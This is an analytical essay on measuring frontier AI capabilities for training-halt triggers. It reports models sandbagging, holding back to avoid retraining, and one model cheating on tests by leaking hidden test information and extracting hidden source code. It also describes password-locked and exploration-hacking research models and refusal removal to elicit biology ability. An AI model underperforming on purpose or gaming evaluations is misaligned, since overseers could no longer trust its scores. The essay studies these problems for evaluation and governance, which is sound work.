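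Even 100 million tokens may not be enough. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026 and reports steady gains with no plateau. In the later study, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to lack the ability to go further, while the newer Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps, which probably left it little room to improve.

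These results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts.

### Why a fixed budget may miss more over time

The study gives some reason to doubt that a fixed compute budget understates every model's capability by the same amount, so an inspector may not be able to rely on a single correction. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models' scores rose more steeply with added compute once the models had begun to succeed. The rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks, so the pattern is far from universal.

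McFadyen and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing models task by task. Newer models solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they solved them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent. Harder tasks tend to be long, and long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own hacking tasks, taking the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. In both sets, token use rose with the time a skilled human would need.

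Suppose a budget covers tasks of up to two hours. An old model that can do only one-hour tasks would score the same with a larger budget, because it would fail the longer tasks anyway. A new model that can do ten-hour tasks would appear limited to two-hour tasks, so the same budget would produce an elicitation gap of eight hours.

An inspector can't yet use AISI's figures to work out how many tokens a task of a given length needs, because they are inconsistent. The institute says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, which is at least a hundredfold increase for a task 60 times as long. But it also says that the relationship follows a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which implies an increase of at most about 60-fold. As of July, AISI had not yet published the full analysis.

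*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The second finding conflicts with AISI's claim that newer models gain more from each increase in budget. If MIRI's findings are right, a test with a fixed budget would still miss more capability each year, because newer models would keep improving with tokens beyond that budget.

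Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given more computation per task than they used in training. He expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

### What happens to time horizons

AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per hacking task when it estimates models' time horizons. It keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. If an agreement required training to halt at a horizon of 8 hours, training could continue under the first estimate but would have to stop under the second.

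AISI also found that progress looked faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. Over 200 days, a horizon that doubles every 50 days grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every 80 days grows less than sixfold. An inspector's correction from the start of that period would be far too small by the end.

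The 14-hour estimate is itself uncertain because, in May, the longest task in AISI's set took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon, a problem METR has also had. A low token budget therefore keeps the trend measurable, but an inspector shouldn't use the resulting estimate to conclude that a model is below a trigger.

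### Unrealistic feedback and the cost of large budgets

A developer could object to an unwelcome result on the grounds that real users have nobody to tell them whether each answer is right. Removing this feedback made little difference on FrontierMath, where the gain from a larger budget was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it. The objection is stronger for Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain fell from 15.5 points with feedback to 8.3 without it.

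The scoring also helped the models by crediting any correct answer in a run, even one the model had discarded. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The conclusions about larger budgets did not change. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out the right answers and recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

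I give the objection little weight for hacking, because an intruder can see whether an attack has worked. It is much stronger for open-ended expert reasoning, where checking an answer may take weeks. A trigger for AI research would probably fall in between, because an agent can measure whether its new training code runs faster but can't so easily check whether it has chosen a promising line of research.

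Cost is a fairly weak objection at 50 million tokens, where AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, running all 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times would cost about $3,600, which a criminal group could easily afford. Costs rise quickly at larger token budgets, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget again. AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding an existing program from scratch. Few attackers would pay for many runs of that length today, though more will be able to as prices fall.

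Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is so small that almost every attempt fails, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the budget that minimizes this cost, to test thoroughly without overspending. That budget may be too low for a training trigger, because someone who needs only one success, such as a single break-in, may be willing to spend far more than the lowest cost per success.

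The objection also assumes that the danger comes from outside users, but a training trigger is partly about what the developer could do with the model, such as speeding up its own research. Frontier developers own or rent very large amounts of computing power and can use it on a few important tasks. A capability that appears only at a billion tokens per task is therefore some reassurance about petty criminals, but very little about the company that trained the model.

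## Fine-tuning experiments on hidden and suppressed capability

A larger token budget does little to show what a model can do if the model refuses a task or performs below its ability. Better prompts often fail to fix this, so testers may first have to fine-tune the model.

Refusals are the most visible form of suppressed capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights. The model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

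In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. For the purposes of a training trigger, the two models are about equally capable, because a developer can remove its own model's refusals.

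A model may also lack practice in a test's format, as METR's raw GPT-4 did when it scored 5% on agent tasks. Or it may perform below its ability for reasons the testers don't know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. They compare a developer deliberately hiding a model's capabilities to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

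Fine-tuning might bring out the missing ability in all these cases, but testers normally can't check whether it has, because nobody knows the true score.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ability themselves, in password-locked models. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give a strong model's answers with the password and a much weaker model's answers without it. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the models' score with the password.

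If L is the locked score, U the score with the password and E the score after elicitation, the share of the hidden ability that testers recovered is

R = (E − L) / (U − L).

A model that scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. The score with the password, U, stands in for the attainable capability C.

Training on correct demonstrations worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. Training was much less effective when the demonstrations came from outside the range of subjects the researchers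 had locked.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but well short of its true ability, however many examples it saw. On a task about explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations did not fully restore the model's ability, probably because it could not imitate them closely.

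### When testers can only reward good answers

When testers can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the programming ability this way. They had less success in mathematics because the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

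A model that deliberately avoids good answers could cause the same problem. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built 14-billion-parameter models that held back on biology or AI research tasks. On one programming benchmark, the model passed about 65% of the tests normally and 20% when it held back. Reinforcement learning did not restore the ability of the most strongly locked version. In a biology experiment, the locked model's accuracy fell during training that rewarded accuracy, while an ordinary model's rose.

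Training on demonstrations restored the capabilities that training on rewards had failed to restore. The biology model recovered fully after 10 training steps, and the programming model after about 100. The programming demonstrations came from a smaller model, but the researchers kept only the high-scoring ones. This suggests that an inspector may not need a stronger model to supply examples if someone can tell good answers from bad. The researchers tested only one reinforcement learning method, on one family of models, and a better method might have recovered more.

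### Later tests of prompting and steering

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and models with "circuit-breaking", which disrupts the model's internal activity to make the hidden ability harder to bring out. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities and steering failed, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

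Le and colleagues challenged the result on steering. They set selected internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly, and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on 11 locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. This matched fine-tuning on every model. The method also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on another, and it failed on a circuit-broken model. It needs a record of the model's internal activity when the model answers honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got this record by using the password, which an inspector would not have.

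Other recent work supports fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still treats it as a strong method that needs few demonstrations. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training overcame a password lock on a newer model with 35 billion parameters, but was only partly effective on a model they had hardened against elicitation.

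### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could do this without knowing which models had hidden capabilities. One team prepared five models, including two versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that deliberately underperformed on at least one benchmark. A second team had to identify those two.

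The second team first relied on reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity, and it classified only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that just one model was fit for deployment, and that model was holding back on almost everything.

When the team could also train the models, training on a single correct demonstration revealed one model's hidden ability. The other model was hiding its ability on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. A later check showed that training on one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points. Training that only removed refusals recovered no hidden ability in either model. An inspector with a tight deadline could also miss a hidden ability, even with a method that works.

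Training on demonstrations also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, by 10 points in one case, so a jump after training does not prove sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less for a capability finding, because the authorised body has to establish what the model can do, not why it scored badly before.

An evaluator needs to know whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The password had raised the second model's hacking score by only 13 points, far less than the demonstration did, so the score with the password was not the model's limit. The hacking result may show what a developer could achieve with a small amount of inexpensive training. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves, so that result is almost no evidence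 of general ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI examined the outsider gap for gpt-oss, meaning what outsiders could do with the model after its release. Nobody had deliberately hidden an ability in this model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make one version better at biology and another better at cybersecurity.

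They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level. A model rated "High" in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

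In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On external tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it about matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's model with web browsing by 3 to 5 points. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but most of its gains came from browsing and removing refusals.

Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model still scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried training on demonstrations and choosing the best of several possible actions, but no extra method added more than 4 points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

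Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and included no examples of previously unknown real-world vulnerabilities. They used simple scaffolds and did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, so it doesn't weaken the case for release.

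The comparison with o3 is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants to adapt the study to a training trigger. It supports the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly. The researchers acknowledge a different problem with the comparison to rival models, which is that a series of releases could each add little risk over the last and still reach a dangerous level together. Parties to an agreement with a fixed trigger would need to measure models against that trigger.

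The study also relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues modelled their biology experiment on that study, and their locked model resisted the training. A flat training curve can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is avoiding answers that would reveal one. There is no sign that gpt-oss was hiding an ability. In cybersecurity, demonstrations from a stronger model did not help either, which makes a lack of ability more likely.

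### When elicitation can bound a risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions behind using elicitation to put an upper limit on what people could do with a model, or on what the model might do itself. In simplified form, they are:

1. The model and its surroundings stay the same, or testers repeat the test when they change.
2. The testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for.
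3. The model is unlikely to be sandbagging. If it might be, conditions 4 to 6 must hold.
4. The training includes the kinds of task on which the model might hold back.
5. The training signal penalises poor performance, which requires good enough demonstrations or graders.
6. Training actually removes the behaviour that it penalises.

The gpt-oss study did fairly well on the testers' ability, because OpenAI's team probably had more skill and money than most attackers. It did worse on stable conditions. Redwood doubts that any team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community, and recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the tests. But a worrying result from a repeated test comes too late if people have already downloaded the weights. An inspector is in a better position under a training trigger, because the developer still holds the weights and can stop training.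 However, the inspector's team has to match the developer's own engineers, who know the model far better than an ordinary attacker would.

Redwood suggests looking for evidence that a model isn't sandbagging by checking whether its scores follow earlier trends, whether it fails mainly on harder problems and whether it can think of ways to sandbag. The auditing game weakens the case for the second check, because a model that imitated a weaker one left no suspicious pattern of failures. Jang and colleagues cast doubt on the third. They placed files about training in the working environments of 12 frontier models. Another AI model judged that in 18% to 23% of runs, depending on how much the files revealed, the models held back to avoid being retrained. Many models reasoned about their situation without acting on it, and the files were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary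 tests could be far lower.

Sandbagging is easier if a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, cites signs of it in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator Apollo Research could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. That evaluation tested behaviour rather than capability, but awareness could lower capability scores too. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 4%, even when the hint used wording absent from its training. This shows that a model can learn to sandbag in this way, but it does not show how often a model would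 learn to do so unintentionally.

If an inspector can't rule out sandbagging, the choice of training tasks is critical. Redwood expects general helpfulness training to remove widespread habits such as refusals, but not sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks. The experiments are consistent with this. Removing refusals helped gpt-oss in biology but did not help the sandbagging models in the auditing game, and training on other subjects did not expose the model that held back only on hacking. An inspector should therefore train on tasks very close to those that define the trigger, but keep the test questions out of the training data so that the model can't memorise the answers.

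Good demonstrations of those tasks may be hard to find, and the Llama 7B result shows the effect of poor ones. Redwood thinks people can compensate for a while by working slowly, for instance by spending a week on an example of a task that an AI does in five minutes. But human examples may suit a model badly even before it surpasses people. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. This problem could affect a trigger for AI research early, and reinforcement learning would be a less dependable substitute for good demonstrations.

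The assumption that training removes the behaviour has the most support, since good demonstrations recovered most or all of the hidden ability in nearly every experiment. Redwood accepts some shortfall if a safety margin covers it. The main doubt is whether models that researchers locked on purpose resemble ones that learn to hold back on their own. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later, although training eventually unlocked both. These experiments can also test only the recovery of abilities that researchers already know about. If a future model had an ability that nobody had seen, an inspector would have no password to unlock it and so could not measure how much they had missed.

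## The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation: deep access without a usable upper estimate

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in testing that its score could have been either too low or too high, whereas a model that holds back gets a score that is too low. METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's time horizon, the largest more than 20 times the smallest, and did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

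OpenAI gave METR more access than an ordinary customer gets. METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold, though it noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

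### Three time horizons from the same runs

If an agreement set its training trigger at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the finding would depend entirely on how the inspector scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Finding with a 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
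| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Reached |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That seems fair, since the model didn't do the assigned work, but the model might have been able to do it honestly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. It may also be too high, because METR can only count cheating as failure when it detects it. Counting every cheat as a success would credit the model with work it didn't do.

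Leaving out the affected runs was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The parties could choose a scoring rule in advance, which would at least stop them from arguing for whichever rule gave the result they wanted. But if cheating always counts as failure, a developer who wants a low score benefits from a model that cheats a lot. It would be better to close the loophole and run the task again, much as METR's guidelines recommend for spurious failures, although the model might then find another loophole.

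Even the lowest estimate would not comfortably place the model below the threshold. Its confidence interval extends to 40 hours, and METR's earlier protocol advised evaluators to keep testing until the whole interval was below the threshold.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence for one company's release decision, but rival governments might not trust scores from the developer, and the trend can't show whether a model has jumped ahead of it.

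METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The ceiling of the test suite

Cheating was only part of the difficulty, because METR was already running out of tasks that were hard enough. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks its results, METR explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

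p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours and b at 1, the model would complete 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

To estimate H, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than H. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", because just 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, horizons of 50 and 500 hours fit the results about equally well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem and gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. An inspector using this suite could not show that a strong model was below a 40-hour trigger, however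 many times they ran the tests.

Longer tasks are hard to add because timing one person on an 80-hour task takes two working weeks, and that person may fail. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took 8 hours or more, and had estimated the others.

Changing the suite can also change the finding. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected some older ones and moved the tests to different software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. If the trigger had been three hours, the revision would have changed the finding from "not reached" to "reached". The new estimate was within the old confidence interval, so the two were consistent, but a government whose developer had to stop training might still see a contradiction.

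### METR's November update

On 20 November, METR raised the upper limit of what its tasks could measure, reporting new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimated would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the main result as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length of task that leading models can complete doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

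A working week is about 40 hours, so Astra would be right at the invented trigger, where small errors in the human times matter a great deal. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much they matter. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in it:

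- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals for individual models widened by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The last of these would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. This is one blogger's work, and AI wrote nearly all the code, so the exact figures need checking. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. But if the results hold, an inspector could know fairly well how fast capabilities are growing without knowing whether a particular model has passed a trigger.

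The models were less impressive on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

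### Small open-world tests

Evaluators can go further in this direction with open-world tests, in which people judge a model's results on a few long, realistic tasks instead of having a program score hundreds of tasks. The aim is to find the best the model can do rather than its average, so testers can spend days on a single attempt, fix faults in the set-up and read the full record of the model's work. Cheating is easier to spot this way, and evaluators don't need to time a group of humans first.

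For a capability finding, such tests are useful mainly when the model succeeds. If a model independently carried out a research project that the parties had agreed was beyond the trigger, one well-documented success could be enough for a finding. A few failures would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the capability. The parties would also have to agree on who judges the work. METR's staff are well placed to recognise a useful evaluation, but a government facing a halt in training might dispute their opinion more readily than an automatic score.

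### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR also had four researchers investigate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to data on training compute, results from unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free tokens.

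METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

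Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. If a training trigger were set at a doubling of research speed, the main estimate would fall just below it, with a confidence interval extending well to either side.

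The access did let METR include new models that Anthropic had not released, so its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. An inspector who tests only public products may therefore be testing the wrong models.

Other internal evidence was less useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these polls very little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

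Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. It also acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have read it differently.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is serious and would be greater under an international agreement, where the other developers might be in a rival country. But governments are unlikely to halt training because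 of evidence they can't see. They might accept a compromise where a small group of inspectors from several countries sees everything and publishes only its conclusions.

Critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the company still decides whether to grant such access. An agreement would have to make it a legal right.

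Even with this access, METR did not reach a definite finding on a related question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An inspector who has to report a threshold as either "reached" or "not reached" would need a rule for classifying a "plausible" crossing.

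### Evidence that benchmarks overstate real work

METR's figures might also make models look more capable than they are in practice. Ramez Naam argued this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research. He found that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

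Part of this gap comes from whose time METR measures. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold.

The 80% standard also makes the time horizon much shorter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's 50% horizon is therefore probably around two hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. Two hours is still far below a working week, but a 35% success rate on longer tasks would matter to a developer that can run many attempts and keep the good ones.

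Everyday use can also understate a model's full ability. A researcher who hands over a task to save time may give up after one poor attempt, whereas someone testing the model's limits would try again with a better prompt. But OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October, so poor elicitation seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to establish. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warned its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as models improved. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate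 would be 52%. If three quarters were software tasks, it would be about 39%, even if the model had not changed.

Naam's data are good evidence that a 40-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean 40 hours of real research, but they don't justify lowering a model's score when the trigger is also expressed in benchmark hours. The parties could account for the difference when they set the trigger. They could instead define the trigger by success on real research tasks, but the inspector would then depend on the developer's internal records, and the developer could lower its own score by giving its agents harder work.

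## Company safety policies: numerical buffers and "cannot rule out" decisions

AI companies' own safety policies already require them to act on evidence as uncertain as METR's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most instructive of these because the company set a numerical safety margin in 2023, dropped the number a year later and published its reasons.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards, so approaching ASL-3 could halt training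 until the safeguards were ready.

### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic expressed its margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, trains another with the same number of operations but better methods. If the new model performs as well as one trained the old way with 4 × 10^25 operations, it has four times the effective compute of the first model.

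The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It designed the tests to trigger at a level below the one that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold gap between the two.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and it passes. By the next test, the model has reached 396 units. The tests now trigger and Anthropic pauses, with this much room left:

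buffer / testing interval = 6 / 4 = 1.5.

Most of the buffer therefore covers growth between tests. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover any training that continues during testing, plus any capability the testers fail to elicit. If they miss an improvement equivalent to doubling the effective compute, a model that looks like 396 units performs like 792, which is past the danger level. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a doubling on the tasks they helped with. Anthropic's testers had to use the best techniques they knew, so they would not normally miss an enhancement that large, but a factor of 1.5 leaves little room if they do. The worst case is also uncommon. A model that passed at 30 units would face its next test at 120 and stop with a factor of 5 to spare.

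The three-month deadline covered improvements that the measure of effective compute might miss. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, which doesn't change when someone builds a better scaffold. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives an informal estimate, in a footnote, that post-training enhancements are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, they would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and about 1.7 in six. Multiplied by a fourfold increase from training, the total would be about 5.3 after three months, just inside the sixfold buffer, and about 6.9 after six months, outside it.

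According to the same footnote, effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024 from larger training runs, better algorithms and post-training enhancements combined. At that rate, a developer would use up the whole buffer in about six months.

### Turning the buffer into a test score

Testers also need to know which score lies a factor of six below the danger level. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads itself across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

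This scoring includes its own elicitation margin. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that someone could probably improve such a model easily. But it gave no calculation linking half of five tasks to a sixfold gap in effective compute, so an outsider could not have checked whether the real buffer was sixfold or twofold.

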